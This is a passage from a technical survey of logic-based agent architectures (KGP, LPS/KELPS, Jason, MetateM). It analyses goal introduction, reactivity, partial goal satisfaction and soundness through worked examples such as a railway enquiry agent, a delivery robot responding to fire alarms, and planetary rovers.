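The usual fairness assumption does not exclude this run, because taking the taxi does not stay possible. In each round, the agent can take it only between planning and the next goal introduction. A stronger assumption, that the agent infinitely often takes any step that is infinitely often possible, would exclude the run. But the designer cannot enforce this assumption if the agent must record every message and return to goal introduction, because other people decide when to send messages.

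A more practical condition is a gap between messages. With the basic version of goal introduction, the agent acts if the four transitions after some message are GI, RE, PI and AE, with no new message among them.

### Keeping the plan

Goal introduction has a variant that keeps the old tree when a new goal has equivalent time constraints, but this variant does not help here. At time 5 the old goal must hold between 1 and 7 and the new one between 5 and 11, so their constraints are not equivalent and the agent still discards its plan. Even with a fixed deadline, the constraints would differ if the goal's earliest time advanced with the current time.

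We could match goals by their fluents and ignore their times, but we would then have to specify which deadline the agent uses. If it keeps the old one, the taxi ride has already timed out, because the latest permitted time for it was 5. If it takes the new one, it can run reactivity at 6 and take the taxi at 7. This second option requires a rule for acting straight after reactivity, which the 2008 paper lacks but Sadri and Toni list in their 2005 version of the normal cycle.

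Even this version does not guarantee that the agent acts. If messages arrive at 4, 7, 10 and so on, the agent keeps its plan but returns to goal introduction whenever it is about to carry out the plan. This version does reduce the gap needed from four transitions to three, because the agent no longer has to plan again.

Kakas and colleagues also suggest calling goal introduction less often, for example only once the current goals have been achieved or have timed out. An agent that waits until it has reached home or missed its deadline records advertisements and continues. The drawback is that it does the same when it learns that its battery is low. A designer could avoid this with a cycle rule that calls goal introduction only after observations that matter to the choice of goals, such as a low battery, but would have to know in advance which observations matter.

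When plans have several actions, an agent can lose progress even if it acts in every round. Suppose the businessman can go home by train or by bus, and the station and the bus stop are in opposite directions. The agent plans to take the train and sends him towards the station. When a message arrives, it discards the plan and makes another, which may use the bus. The definition of planning does not determine which of several possible plans the agent chooses, so it can alternate between them forever, carrying out infinitely many actions without bringing him any closer to home. Keeping the tree prevents this, because the agent continues with the plan it started.

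### Behaviour profiles

The same goals and plans can lead to different results if the agent takes its steps in a different order. In *Variety of Behaviours Through Profiles in Logic-Based Agents*, Sadri and Toni (2005) studied the behaviour profiles a designer can produce by changing the cycle theory. A focused agent prefers to continue a plan it has begun, and a punctual agent does what is most urgent.

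Which of these makes more progress depends on the deadlines and on interruptions. Suppose an agent has two goals, A and B, and can carry out one action at a time, starting at 11. Each goal needs two actions in order, and the latest times at which the agent can still carry them out are:

- a₁ at 11 and a₂ at 13, for goal A;
- b₁ at 12 and b₂ at 14, for goal B.

The punctual agent carries out a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ in that order and achieves both goals. The focused agent carries out a₁ and a₂, but by time 13 it is too late for b₁, so it achieves only A.

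Suppose an observation arrives at time 13 and goal introduction replaces both goals with others. The focused agent has already achieved A, while the punctual agent has achieved neither goal. Both have carried out two actions, so they would score equally on a measure of plan completion.

A cautious agent, which senses preconditions before it acts, has a similar trade-off. It avoids actions that would fail, but sensing takes time. If taking a taxi had a precondition to check, a window of six units would be too short for this agent. None of the three profiles helps against the advertisements if every message still leads to the basic version of goal introduction, because the agent loses its plan before its preferences about actions can affect what it does.

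### Measuring partial satisfaction

KGP's definition of "achieved" has only two values, so an agent cannot use it to tell whether a goal is nearly achieved. van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012), in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*, proposed a framework for degrees of satisfaction. Each goal has

- a progress metric, which is a set A of values with an ordering;
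- a completion value a_min in A, which the agent must reach or exceed;
- an appraisal function φ(s), which gives the value reached in state s;
- an upper bound φ̂(s, m), the highest value the agent could reach from s with means m, such as its plans and resources.

The value of φ̂(s, m) must be at least φ(s). The ordering must also let the agent compare its current value with a_min, because otherwise the agent could not tell when it has finished.

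Their example is an emergency team that must secure the area around a leaking chemical plant by blocking three roads. The metric is the number of roads closed, so a_min = 3. Suppose the team has closed one road and has equipment for one more, so φ = 1 and φ̂ = 2. Since φ̂ is less than a_min, the team cannot secure the area with what it has. If headquarters sends a second team to close one of the roads, φ̂ rises to 3 and the goal may be achievable, but the teams could still fail, for example because the second team gets stuck. Guaranteeing success would require a lower bound of at least 3 on the number of roads the teams will close.

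The choice of metric matters because the team can block the third road at either of two places. If the metric counted barriers instead of closed roads, one barrier on the second road and one at each of the two places on the third would bring it to 3, even though the first road was still open.

The conclusion that a goal is out of reach is only as reliable as φ̂. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith allow both functions to return estimates. They note that if φ̂ is too high or φ too low, the agent may pursue a goal that is impossible or already complete. If φ̂ is too low or φ too high, it may stop too soon. For example, a team that expects six people in a forest stops searching after finding six, even if there is a seventh.

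### Estimating completeness from resources and effects

The framework does not specify how an agent should calculate these values. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) estimates completeness from the resources a goal consumes and the effects it should bring about. The method uses a goal-plan tree, in which each goal has alternative plans and each plan has subgoals, and updates the tree's resource estimates as the agent acts. The paper implements this method in CAN, the predecessor of CANPLAN2.

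In a simplified calculation, completeness is the energy used so far divided by the sum of the energy used and the energy still needed. Suppose a Mars rover has used 30 units of energy on an experiment, and its possible plans for finishing need between 10 and 30 more. The experiment is then between 50% (30/60) and 75% (30/40) complete. An estimate based on effects gives 67% if two of the experiment's three intended effects (a sample collected, analysed and reported) hold.

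The two kinds of estimate can differ after a detour. Suppose the rover has used 30 units of energy and needs 30 more, but then drives into a dead end and returns to where it was, using another 60. Its energy-based completeness rises from 50% to 90/120, or 75%, although it is no closer to finishing. The effect-based estimate stays the same.

Harland and colleagues also discuss maintenance goals, which require the agent to keep something true, such as the rover always having enough charge to return to base. Suppose the rover has 50 units of charge and needs 20 to return, and two experiments would use 15 and 20 units. Completing both would leave only 15, but completing either one alone would leave at least 30. The rover can therefore drop or postpone an experiment before its battery runs low. The businessman's agent, in contrast, considers recharging only once its battery is low.

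Harland and colleagues intend their estimates as a snapshot that helps an agent decide whether to continue, suspend or abandon what it is doing. They assume that the agent's beliefs are generally true and its plans generally succeed, and they leave out interactions between goals. An agent might use the estimates to favour the goal closest to completion, or the one furthest from it for fairness. Always favouring nearly complete goals can leave a long task waiting forever if short ones keep arriving and overtaking it.

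A high estimate therefore does not guarantee that the agent will finish. A guarantee requires a proof that some measure of the remaining work reaches zero in every run, for instance using the "leads-to" relation used to verify agent programs. The energy-based percentage is a poor measure for this proof because the rover could keep raising it indefinitely by driving into dead ends. The number of remaining actions is better, provided that the agent keeps its plan and new actions do not keep being added.

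## Reactive awareness

In the abstract of *A Formal Analysis of KGP Agents*, Sadri and Toni report results on reactive awareness, an agent's awareness of its own reactions to changes in its environment. The abstract does not give the formal definition or the theorems, so this section derives its analysis from the definitions that Kakas and colleagues published in 2008.

### Noticing, adopting, acting and recording

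Suppose a member of staff calls the delivery robot and the robot answers. If the robot is a KGP agent, this involves four things:

| What the agent does | Transition | What changes in its state |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the call | POI | KB₀ gains an "observed" record |
| Adopts a reaction | RE | The forest gains a reactive tree |
| Carries out the reaction | AE | Nothing yet |
| Records what it did | AE | KB₀ gains an "executed" record and Σ gains the time |

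The robot may notice a call and have no rule for it, or adopt a reaction and never get round to it. But if it does answer, it always knows that it answered:

1. AE adds the record executed(a, t) for every action a that the body reports having performed at t.
2. Every transition either leaves KB₀ as it is or adds to it, so the record stays there.
3. The event calculus derives happens(a, t) from executed(a, t), so at every later time the agent can derive that it did a at t.

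This is a safety property. The proof needs no fairness assumption and doesn't depend on the cycle theory.

It does not cover reactions that are sensing actions, such as checking the tray after a bump. Recording each answered check as executed, which the trip to Denver also required, covers these reactions unless the sensor returns nothing, because then there is no record.

The proof also doesn't establish whether the agent knows why it acted. A reactive tree contains the reaction but no link to the observation or the rule behind it. A robot that leaves the building after an alarm has separate records of the alarm and of leaving. It could compare these with its rules and infer that it left because of the alarm, but it would be wrong if it had already planned to leave for another reason.

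### The form of a reactive rule

A reactive rule has the form

Body ⇒ Reaction, TC

where TC is a set of time constraints. The reaction is either one action, assume_happens(a, T), or one goal, assume_holds(ℓ, T). The body must contain at least one trigger, which is a record in KB₀ that

- the agent observed a fluent,
- the agent observed another agent's action, or
- the agent executed an action itself.

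The body can also contain conditions on what holds or happens at some time, and on what the agent currently plans. The plan condition is what the rule for ordering a plane ticket by phone needs:

```
observed(¬connection, T), assume_happens(buy_online, T′)
    ⇒ assume_happens(order_by_phone, T″),  T″ > T
```

In the railway example, the businessman's agent, psa, asks the station's agent, svs, when a train arrives. In shortened notation, svs has these rules:

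```
observed(C, ask(Q, D), T), holds_at(have_info(Q, I), T)
    ⇒ assume_happens(inform(C, Q, I, D), T′),  T′ > T

observed(C, ask(Q, D), T), holds_at(no_info(Q), T)
    ⇒ assume_happens(refuse(C, Q, D), T′),  T′ > T

assume_happens(inform(C, Q, I, D), T), assume_happens(refuse(C, Q, D), T′)
    ⇒ false
```

Here C is the agent asking, Q is its question, I is the information and D identifies the dialogue. The first two rules apply to every request and require a reply at some later time. The last line is an ordinary integrity constraint that forbids svs from planning both an answer and a refusal to the same question in the same dialogue.

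### Computing reactions by abduction

The reactivity capability looks for an abductive answer to the empty query. It assumes that everything in the non-reactive trees will happen or hold, and then looks for further assumptions that satisfy all the reactive rules and all the planning constraints. Suppose svs recorded a request from psa at time 5, in dialogue d, and runs RE at time 7:

1. It started with no information about the train and has received none, so it derives no_info at 5.
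2. The body of the refusal rule therefore holds, and the body of the rule for answering does not.
3. To satisfy the refusal rule, it assumes refuse(psa, arrival, d) at a new time τ, with τ > 5.
4. The planning constraints require any action it has not yet executed to be in the future, so τ > 7.

RE then makes the refusal the root of a new tree. It does no planning, because the reaction is an abducible. If a rule calls for a goal instead of an action, PI has to plan for it later.

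An agent can also satisfy a rule without adopting anything. If a call requires the robot to visit an office and its plan already includes a visit at a permitted time, the rule is satisfied from the start.

The definition does not require the set of assumptions to be minimal, so an answer may include actions that no rule requires, such as a message to an agent that never asked for anything. To prove that an agent reacts only when a rule requires it, we have to require the set to be minimal.

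RE also needs the repair to planning by which an assumed fluent ends its own negation. Without this repair, an agent that has the goal of having a visa but knows it has none cannot react to anything unless it also finds an action that would get it the visa.

SOCS developed a proof procedure called CIFF to compute such answers. CIFF combines abduction with constraint solving, and SOCS proved two soundness results for it. As with planning, soundness does not guarantee that CIFF finds a reaction whenever one exists.

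### The train enquiry

The example continues with the central office, co, sending svs the arrival time, and psa asking again:

| Time | Transition of svs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | POI | Records the request that psa sent at 3 |
| 7 | RE | Adopts a refusal |
| 10 | AE | Sends the refusal and records it |
| 17 | POI | Records co's message, sent at 15, that the train arrives at 18 |
| 25 | POI | Records psa's second request, sent at 20 |
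| 28 | RE | Adopts an answer |
| 30 | AE | Sends the answer and records it |

At 30, svs has a record of both requests and both replies, and it can match each reply to its request because the two dialogues have different identifiers. Nothing similar linked the alarm to leaving the building.

The rules test whether svs had the information when it recorded the request. Because svs recorded the first request at time 5, co's message at time 17 doesn't oblige svs to answer that request, and psa has to ask again.

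This would change if co had sent its message at 4 and svs had received it only at 17. The message would take effect from the time co sent it, so from 17 on svs would derive that it already had the information at 5. Given these beliefs, it should have answered the first request instead of refusing it. Its record of the refusal would still be accurate, but the rule for answering would now apply, and at the next RE svs would adopt an answer in the same dialogue. The constraint against both answering and refusing would not prevent this, because it covers only assumed actions and the refusal is a recorded one.

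The rules also have gaps. The example states that svs initially has no information about this one train. If psa asks about another train, svs can derive neither have_info nor no_info, so neither rule applies, and svs has a record of the request but never replies.

Finally, the rules require a reply after the request but set no deadline. If the arrival time is on the same clock as the agents, the train has been in the station for 12 time units when svs sends its answer.

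### From observation to reaction in the normal cycle

After a passive observation, the normal cycle runs GI and then RE. Suppose for now that AE may come next. If svs has no goals of its own, each request then leads to POI, GI, RE and AE in that order.

GI discards the reactive trees along with the rest of the forest. This does less damage to reactions than to plans, because RE recomputes every reaction from the records in KB₀, which GI does not change. If a second request arrives just after svs has adopted a reply to the first, GI discards that reply, and the next RE adopts it again along with a reply to the second.

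A steady stream of messages can still prevent svs from replying, just as the advertisements kept the businessman's agent from taking a taxi. But svs can answer the whole backlog in a single gap between messages if the gap is long enough for GI, RE and AE, because RE adopts all the missing replies at once and AE can send several messages at the same time.

We can now list what must hold for a trigger that the agent has observed to get a reaction:

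- The conditions of some rule hold for the trigger.
- RE runs after the observation, and all the rules together have an abductive answer whose time constraints can be satisfied.
- Action selection returns the reaction while it still has a permitted time.
- AE runs before the next GI discards the reaction.
- The body performs the action.

If all these conditions hold, the agent carries out the reaction and, unless it is a sensing action, has a record of it. If the reaction is a goal, the agent also needs whatever it would need to achieve any other goal.

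The definition does not guarantee the condition on action selection. It lets action selection return any set of available actions that can happen together, and that set may leave out the reply. But AE repeats until no action is left to select, so a reply without a deadline is eventually selected, unless a message interrupts or the body keeps failing to perform another action.

The condition that RE runs is a problem for triggers that do not come from passive observation. In the printed rules, RE can follow only GI. If the agent learns something by active observation or a sensing action, it may finish planning and acting for all its current goals before it runs GI and then RE to react.

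This also affects plan repair. The rule for ordering by phone applies only while the agent plans to buy online. In the normal cycle, GI runs immediately before RE, and the basic version of GI discards all plans, so the rule no longer applies when the agent checks it. If goal decision fails, GI leaves the plan in place and the rule can still apply. Otherwise, a designer has to let RE follow AE directly for the agent to find at 7 that the connection is off, react at 8 and order at 9.

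With the normal cycle as printed and the basic version of GI, reactivity can hardly repair plans. The version of GI that keeps old trees would help when the goal's deadline is fixed.

### Rules with no consistent answer

Suppose the designer of svs adds a rule requiring it to refuse every request it receives at night. At time 40, during the night, another agent asks about the train, and svs knows the arrival time. One rule requires svs to answer and the new rule requires it to refuse, but svs may not plan both responses in the same dialogue. No set of assumptions satisfies all the constraints, so the reactivity capability fails.

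When this happens, RE removes all reactive trees. If psa's request is also pending, psa gets no reply either, although nothing is wrong with its request.

The failure is also permanent, so a single request at night stops svs from ever replying to anyone again. The request at 40 stays in KB₀, and both rules test what held at 40, so the conflict recurs at every later RE.

A missed deadline has the same effect. Suppose the designer requires a reply in less than 5 time units by adding T′ < T + 5 to both rules. In the example, svs records the first request at 5 and is ready to reply at 10, which is too late. At the next RE, the refusal rule still requires a refusal before 10. The planning constraints allow an assumed action in the past only if the agent executed it then, and svs did not execute a refusal. So there is no abductive answer, and svs does not reply to the second request either.

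When RE fails, it leaves the agent with no reactive trees and the same time constraints as before. It leaves the same state when it succeeds and finds that no reaction is necessary, so the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. A KGP agent is therefore aware of the reactions it carries out, but it may not know that it has failed to react.

All this assumes that the constraints in an abductive answer must be satisfiable, which the 2008 definition does not require. Without this requirement, reactivity never fails, but RE may add contradictory constraints to C. No goal or action would then have a permitted time, so everything in the forest would count as timed out.

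A designer can avoid the conflict at night by applying the answering rule only to requests received during the day, but with many rules it is hard to check every combination of observations in advance. The designer could instead rank the reactive rules, as goal decision and cycle theories already rank theirs, so that svs would drop the lower-ranked of two conflicting rules and keep the rest. For missed deadlines, RE could ignore any rule whose time limit has passed and record that the agent was too late.

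### A request the agent has already answered

When svs runs RE at 28, its records still contain the first request, and it can derive that it had no information at 5. The body of the refusal rule therefore still holds, although svs sent the refusal at 10. Does the refusal at 10 satisfy the rule?

The head of the rule is assume_happens(refuse, T′). The record of the refusal implies happens(refuse, 10) but not assume_happens(refuse, 10), and the reactivity capability doesn't carry over assumptions from old reactive trees. So svs has to assume a refusal again, and the definition allows two ways of doing so:

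- It assumes a refusal at 10. The planning constraints allow this because svs executed a refusal at 10. RE adds a tree with a refusal at 10, but action selection never returns it because its time has passed, and state revision eventually removes it.
- It assumes a refusal at some time after 28. RE adds a new refusal, and svs sends it.

Both answers contain one assumption about the first request, so requiring minimal answers doesn't determine which to choose. Kakas and colleagues evidently intend a reaction the agent has executed to satisfy the rule, because in their example RE adds only the answer to the second request at 28. Under their printed definition, RE would also add a tree for the first request, even if that tree had no effect.

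If svs always chose a new refusal, it would keep sending refusals without a second request. After the refusal at 10, it would run SR, GI, RE and AE, send another refusal, and repeat this cycle until a message interrupted it. It would have an accurate record of every refusal, so reactive awareness alone does not exclude this behaviour.

If psa had reused the identifier d for its second request, the first request would still require svs to assume a refusal in dialogue d, and the second would require an answer in the same dialogue. The constraint forbids this combination, so RE would fail and svs would stop replying to anyone.

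The problem has to be solved in the reactivity capability, which could count a rule as satisfied once the agent has a record of a suitable reaction at a permitted time. This would also solve the problem with the reused identifier. A designer cannot add "not yet answered" to the body of the rule, because the printed form allows neither negated records nor the current time there. A fluent "answered" would not help either, because the rule could only test its value at some time after the request, and svs had not yet answered at one such time.

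With that change, one action can satisfy several triggers. If alarms ring at 5 and 8 and the robot leaves the building at 10, it has reacted to both. This seems right for alarms but would be wrong for two orders for the same goods, unless the orders have identifiers, as the dialogues do.

### Acting straight after reacting

The trace of the normal cycle relied on AE being able to follow RE. The 2005 note by Sadri and Toni has a rule that allows this, but the appendix to the 2008 paper lets only PI and SI follow RE.

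With the appendix alone, svs stops at time 7. It has just adopted a refusal and has no goals, so PI is not possible. A refusal has no preconditions, so SI is not possible either. The answer to the second request has the precondition that svs has the information, but svs already knows this holds. It could therefore send neither reply.

Kakas and colleagues probably left the rule out of the listing by accident or to save space. They say that the appendix contains the main parts of the cycle theory, and that the normal cycle produces the sequence in the railway example, where AE follows RE directly. Adding the 2005 rule makes the example work. The rule comes from the earlier version of the model, but it uses only action selection, which the 2008 version also has.

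It does not make reactions immediate, because the printed priorities rank PI above everything else after RE. An agent that has adopted a reply and also has a goal to plan for will plan first, and may then have to check an action's preconditions before it replies. If reactions are urgent, the designer can add AE to the transitions that may follow RE and rank it above PI, but the agent will then start planning for its other goals one transition later.

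### Measuring reactivity in Jason

One can also try to measure how reactive an agent is, rather than prove that it reacts. In *Measuring the reactivity of intelligent agent programs*, Zhang (2013) proposed two measures meant to indicate how promptly an agent responds to changes, one for the whole agent and one for its goal-directed behaviour. The measures are for agents written in Jason, a platform for an extended version of AgentSpeak.

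A plan in Jason consists of a triggering event, a context condition and a body of steps. Zhang gives an example with two plans:

```
te : true ← a1; !g; a2
g  : c1   ← a3
```

When the event te occurs, the agent carries out a1 and then looks for a plan to achieve the subgoal g. It carries out a3 only if it believes c1 at that moment. No condition comes before a2, so the agent then carries out a2 whatever has changed in the meantime. The agent can reconsider only when it checks a context condition.

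The structure of the plans therefore affects how well an agent can adapt. If the delivery robot has one plan with the steps "take the lift, cross the basement, release the parcel", it checks its beliefs once, at the start. If crossing the basement is instead a subgoal with two plans, one for when the main door is open and one for when it is locked, the robot checks the door after it leaves the lift.

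Zhang's tool calculates a reactivity score from an agent's plan library by searching a graph of triggering events and subgoals. The experiments varied the subgoals and external events, and included teams of agents that search for gold.

Rewriting a program to raise its score may change what it does. Zhang therefore also defined a behavioural profile, which describes how the actions in a plan library are related, and set out conditions under which a new version preserves the behaviour of the old one.

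A score can rank two versions of a program, and a programmer can calculate it without stating what the agent should react to. But a robot may have many subgoals and context conditions, which give it many chances to adapt its deliveries, and still ignore every call because it has no plan for answering them. A proof that svs eventually answers every request would rule out this kind of failure, but it holds equally for a version that takes 2 units to reply and one that takes 2,000, so it can't rank them.

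Zhang also discusses a method by Bounabat and colleagues that is closer to proof. They describe each reaction by an event, a condition and an action, then translate this into ESTEREL, a programming language for reactive systems, so that a tool can check temporal properties automatically. Zhang objects that the method has no formula for measuring reactivity. However, it can establish that a particular event always leads to a particular action in the system as described, which cannot be inferred from a score.

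## Agents that act to make rules true

KGP agents get goals from both goal decision and reactive rules. Agents written in Logic Production Systems (LPS), a language by Kowalski and Sadri, get them only from reactive rules. Each rule has the form "if antecedent then consequent", and the agent's task is to act so that every rule is true over the whole history of states and events. For example, a rule that requires a response to alarms is true only if the agent responds to every alarm in time.

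A goal that depends on no event is a rule whose antecedent is always true, such as true → drive(T1) ∧ hand_over(T2) ∧ T1 < T2. An agent therefore achieves goals and reacts to events in the same way, by making rules true. Kowalski's abstract in *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2024) describes the rules as the agent's goals and its logic programs as its beliefs.

An LPS rule is about what happens rather than what the agent assumes. If the railway station's agent has already sent a refusal, that refusal would therefore satisfy the rule requiring one, unlike in the KGP model.

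### Rules, plans and states

Kowalski and Sadri (2016), in *Programming in Logic Without Logic Programming*, study KELPS, the part of LPS that has reactive rules but no logic programs. Its rules have the form

antecedent → consequent₁ ∨ … ∨ consequentₙ

A rule's antecedent and each of its alternative consequents are conjunctions of conditions on fluents and events, with constraints on their times. No condition in a consequent may be earlier than one in the antecedent. In one example, when a reliable customer orders an item, the agent must either dispatch it and send an invoice within 3 time units, or send an apology within 5.

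Full LPS adds clauses that define composite events. LPS.js' *Learning Resources for v1.0.x*, the guide to a JavaScript version of LPS, uses them to give alternative plans for one goal. In simplified notation:

```
fire at T1  →  deal_with_fire from T1 to T2
deal_with_fire from T1 to T2  ←  eliminate from T1 to T2
deal_with_fire from T1 to T2  ←  escape from T1 to T2
```

Clauses can also help an agent recognise events. If buying steak counts as buying dinner, and so does buying a burger and fries, a single rule about buying dinner covers both.

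In a version of the fire program for SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, fire is a fluent that "eliminate" terminates. Escaping does not terminate it, so an agent that has escaped must deal with the fire again at every moment until the fire is out. If an event, such as an alarm, triggers the rule instead, the rule applies only once for each event.

The agent keeps only the current state, a set of fluents. If ev is the set of events that happen next, including its own actions, the new state is

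S′ = (S − {p : ev terminates p}) ∪ {p : ev initiates p}

An LPS agent can therefore look up what holds now, whereas a KGP agent has to derive it from past records. Fluents persist unless an update changes them. Kowalski and Sadri prove that the event calculus's persistence axioms are true of the resulting history, even though the agent never reasons with them.

### The execution cycle

At each moment, a KELPS agent goes through four steps:

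1. It compares its rules with the current state and the latest events. If part of an antecedent has become true, it adds a rule that waits for the rest. If the whole antecedent has become true, it starts a goal tree, with the consequent at the root and the alternative plans below it.
2. It compares its plans with the current state and the latest events. If part of a plan has become true, it adds the remainder to the tree. When nothing remains of some plan, it has solved the tree.
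3. It selects candidate actions for the next moment from its plans.
4. It takes in external events, executes a set of candidates compatible with those events and with the preconditions of actions, and updates the state.

Step 1 lets the agent respond to patterns that extend over time without remembering the past. For example, one rule requires it to cry wolf again if it has cried wolf and no help arrives at the next moment. Once it has cried wolf at time 5, it only has to keep the rule "if no help arrives at 6, cry wolf at 7".

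### A fire alarm and a failed plan

Suppose the delivery robot must also respond to fire alarms. It can fetch an extinguisher and spray the fire within 3 time units, or leave the building within 6:

```
Rule:           alarm(T) →  [fetch(T1) ∧ spray(T2) ∧ T < T1 < T2 ≤ T+3]
                         ∨  [leave(T3) ∧ T < T3 ≤ T+6]

Effects:        fetch initiates holding
                taken terminates holding
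                unlock terminates locked

Preconditions:  ¬holding(T−1) ∧ spray(T) → false
                taken(T) ∧ spray(T) → false
                locked(T−1) ∧ leave(T) → false
```

The last two events under "Effects" are external. A colleague may take the extinguisher from the robot, and a guard may unlock the door. The door is locked at the start, and the alarm sounds at time 2.

| Time | External event | Robot's action | State afterwards | Plans left |
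|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | alarm | none | locked | fetch and spray by 5, or leave by 8 |
| 3 | none | fetch | locked, holding | spray by 5, or leave by 8 |
| 4 | taken | none | locked | leave by 8 |
| 5 | none | none | locked | leave by 8 |
| 6 | unlock | none | no fluents | leave by 8 |
| 7 | none | leave | no fluents | none needed |

The robot would have sprayed at time 4, but the colleague takes the extinguisher at that moment, and the second precondition rules out both happening at once. The original plan is still in the tree, so the robot could fetch another extinguisher, but no earlier than time 5. It would then have to spray after time 5, which is past the deadline. With one more time unit, it could fetch at 5 and spray at 6.

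The rule becomes true when the robot leaves at 7. Fetching the extinguisher did not contribute to this, but it remains in the history. An LPS agent can try another plan, but it can't undo its past actions.

If nobody unlocks the door by time 7, the robot misses both deadlines and the rule is false whatever the robot does later. But each goal tree is separate, so the robot can still respond to the next alarm. In the KGP model, one missed deadline can stop an agent from ever reacting again.

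The robot also cannot decide to unlock the door unless one of its plans includes unlocking it. It uses the effects of actions to update its state but, unlike a KGP agent, does not use them to search for new plans.

After time 7 the robot has no record of the alarm or of leaving. It has reacted correctly but is not aware of having done so, and would fail the test of reactive awareness that KGP agents pass. A designer can add the missing memory as a fluent. In Kowalski and Sadri's orders example, the fluent "dispatched" prevents the agent from later apologising for an item it has sent.

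### The soundness theorem

Kowalski and Sadri proved that the cycle is sound, meaning that if the agent eventually solves every goal tree it starts, all its rules and preconditions are true in the resulting history. They proved this first for LPS and then in detail for KELPS. For the robot's rule, the proof is as follows.

1. Suppose the alarm sounds at time i. By step 1 of the cycle, the robot starts a goal tree with the two plans.
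2. Whenever it adds the remainder of a plan to the tree, the part it has removed is already true. So if the remainder comes true, the whole plan does.
3. When nothing remains of a plan, the whole plan is true.
4. One true plan makes the consequent true, so the rule is true for this alarm.

The preconditions are true because step 4 of the cycle never executes actions that violate them.

This is a form of correctness by construction. The rules are the program, and running them builds a history in which they are true, so a designer does not have to prove afterwards that a separate program meets the specification.

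The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will solve its goal trees, because the cycle leaves the agent free to choose any of its candidate actions or none. A robot that stays where it is after the alarm follows the cycle correctly, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. To guarantee that the robot responds, one must also show that its way of choosing actions solves every tree before the deadline. Kowalski and Sadri suggest trying the plan with the earliest deadline first, as the robot did, but they prove nothing about this strategy.

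### Histories the cycle cannot produce

A rule "if A then C" is also true if A never happens or if C happens anyway. The cycle uses neither possibility.

Kowalski and Sadri illustrate this with the rule that if you see a wolf while outdoors, you cry wolf at the next moment. When a wolf appears at time 3, the cycle produces the history in which the agent cries wolf at time 4. But the rule is also true if the agent goes indoors at time 1 and never has to cry wolf, or if it cries wolf at every moment.

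Acting early is often more sensible than these examples suggest. *Reactive Answer Set Programming* (Broda, Sadri and Butler, 2021) describes a shop whose agent must order 20 more copies of an item when a sale leaves fewer than 2 in stock. The agent could keep stock from falling that low by ordering enough in advance, but under the LPS cycle it always waits until the shortage occurs.

The reason is that every action in the cycle comes from a goal tree, and a goal tree starts only when an antecedent has become true. Kowalski and Sadri call a history reactive if it respects the preconditions and every action in it has support, meaning that

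- the action appears in the consequent of some rule;
- the rule's antecedent, and any earlier part of the same plan, came true before the action; and
- the times still allow the rest of the plan.

They prove that the cycle produces only reactive histories and can produce every one of them with suitable choices. The cycle is therefore complete for reactive histories but not for all histories in which the rules are true. A reactive history can also make a rule false, for example if the robot fetches the extinguisher and then does nothing more.

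Requiring support prevents an LPS agent from sending messages that no rule requires, an advantage over KGP's definition of reactivity, which allows them. The agent may still repeat an action from one of its plans. If a delivery fails, for example, a seller can notify the customer of a new time and try again.

But this restriction can make rules impossible to satisfy. Suppose the robot can unlock the door, and the rule requires it to leave exactly one time unit after an alarm. If it unlocks the door at 1 and the alarm sounds at 2, it can leave at 3. The cycle cannot produce this history, because the robot has no reason to unlock the door at 1. Adding "unlock" to the plan would not help, because the robot would then unlock the door at 3 and could leave no earlier than 4. The designer has to add a separate rule, such as one requiring the robot to unlock the door whenever it is locked.

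### Looking ahead with answer sets

Broda and colleagues translate KELPS into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes whole models of a program. The models must be finite, so Broda and colleagues set a last time n, after which nothing happens. They prove that the models the solver computes correspond exactly to the reactive histories up to n in which all the rules are true.

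In their example, an alarm sounds at time 2 and someone unlocks the door at time 4. With n = 7, the solver finds histories in which the agent evacuates at time 5, 6 or 7. It discards histories in which the agent never evacuates, although the cycle would allow them.

A designer can also relax the translation to obtain histories in which the agent acts before the trigger or prevents it. The solver can rank histories too. If each apology to a customer adds one penalty point, the agent in the top-ranked history supplies the item whenever it can.

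The solver can look ahead only because it receives the external events up to n as input. A plan that relies on an unlocking at time 4 may fail if the guard comes late.

The cut-off at n can also hide a violation. Suppose a rule requires the robot to leave if smoke is present one time unit after an alarm. If n = 3 and the alarm sounds at 3, the smoke at 4 is beyond the cut-off, so the rule counts as true even if the robot stays. Broda and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every fluent in an antecedent is no later than some event in it. The smoke rule does not meet this condition, because its fluent (smoke) comes after its only event (the alarm).

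### MetateM: from past to future

In MetateM, the program is a set of formulas of temporal logic. Fisher (1996), in *An introduction to executable temporal logics*, explains running such a program as building a model of it, state by state. Conditions on the past determine constraints on the future, an idea from the logician Dov Gabbay. With ○p for "p holds at the next moment", programs consist of three kinds of rule:

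- start ⇒ p ∨ q, which constrains the first state;
- p ⇒ ○(q ∨ r), which constrains the next state;
- p ⇒ ◇q, which commits the agent to making q true eventually.

The agent handles the third kind with the equivalence ◇q ↔ q ∨ ○◇q. It either makes q true now or passes the commitment on to the next state. Fisher, in *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, gives the procedure for building each new state:

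1. Collect everything the rules require of the next state.
2. Add any new commitments to the end of the list of postponed ones.
3. Go through the list from the front and fulfil each commitment that is consistent with what the state already has to satisfy.
4. Choose a state that satisfies all of this.
5. If there is a contradiction, or the run is going round in a loop without fulfilling a commitment, return to an earlier choice and try another option.

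Fisher's example is a planetary rover that must eventually explore whatever it detects, but cannot explore minerals and water at the same time. Here are its runs under two orderings of the list:

| State | Detected | Explored, oldest commitment first | Explored, minerals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minerals, water | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | minerals, water | minerals | minerals |
| 2 | minerals, water | water | minerals |
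| 3 | minerals | minerals | minerals |
| 4 | water | water | minerals |
| 5 | nothing | minerals | water |
| 6 | nothing | water | nothing |

Both rovers fulfil their commitments here, but only because the detections stop. If the second rover kept detecting minerals, it would never explore the water.

Fisher lets designers reorder the agent's list of commitments between states so that the agent can deliberate about its goals. For example, an agent that wants lunch can move "make lunch" ahead of "eat lunch". The correctness theorem therefore requires a fair ordering, meaning that if a commitment stays on the list forever, then from some point on the agent must keep trying to fulfil it. Always taking the oldest commitment first is fair. With a fair ordering, the procedure builds a model of the rules if and only if one exists.

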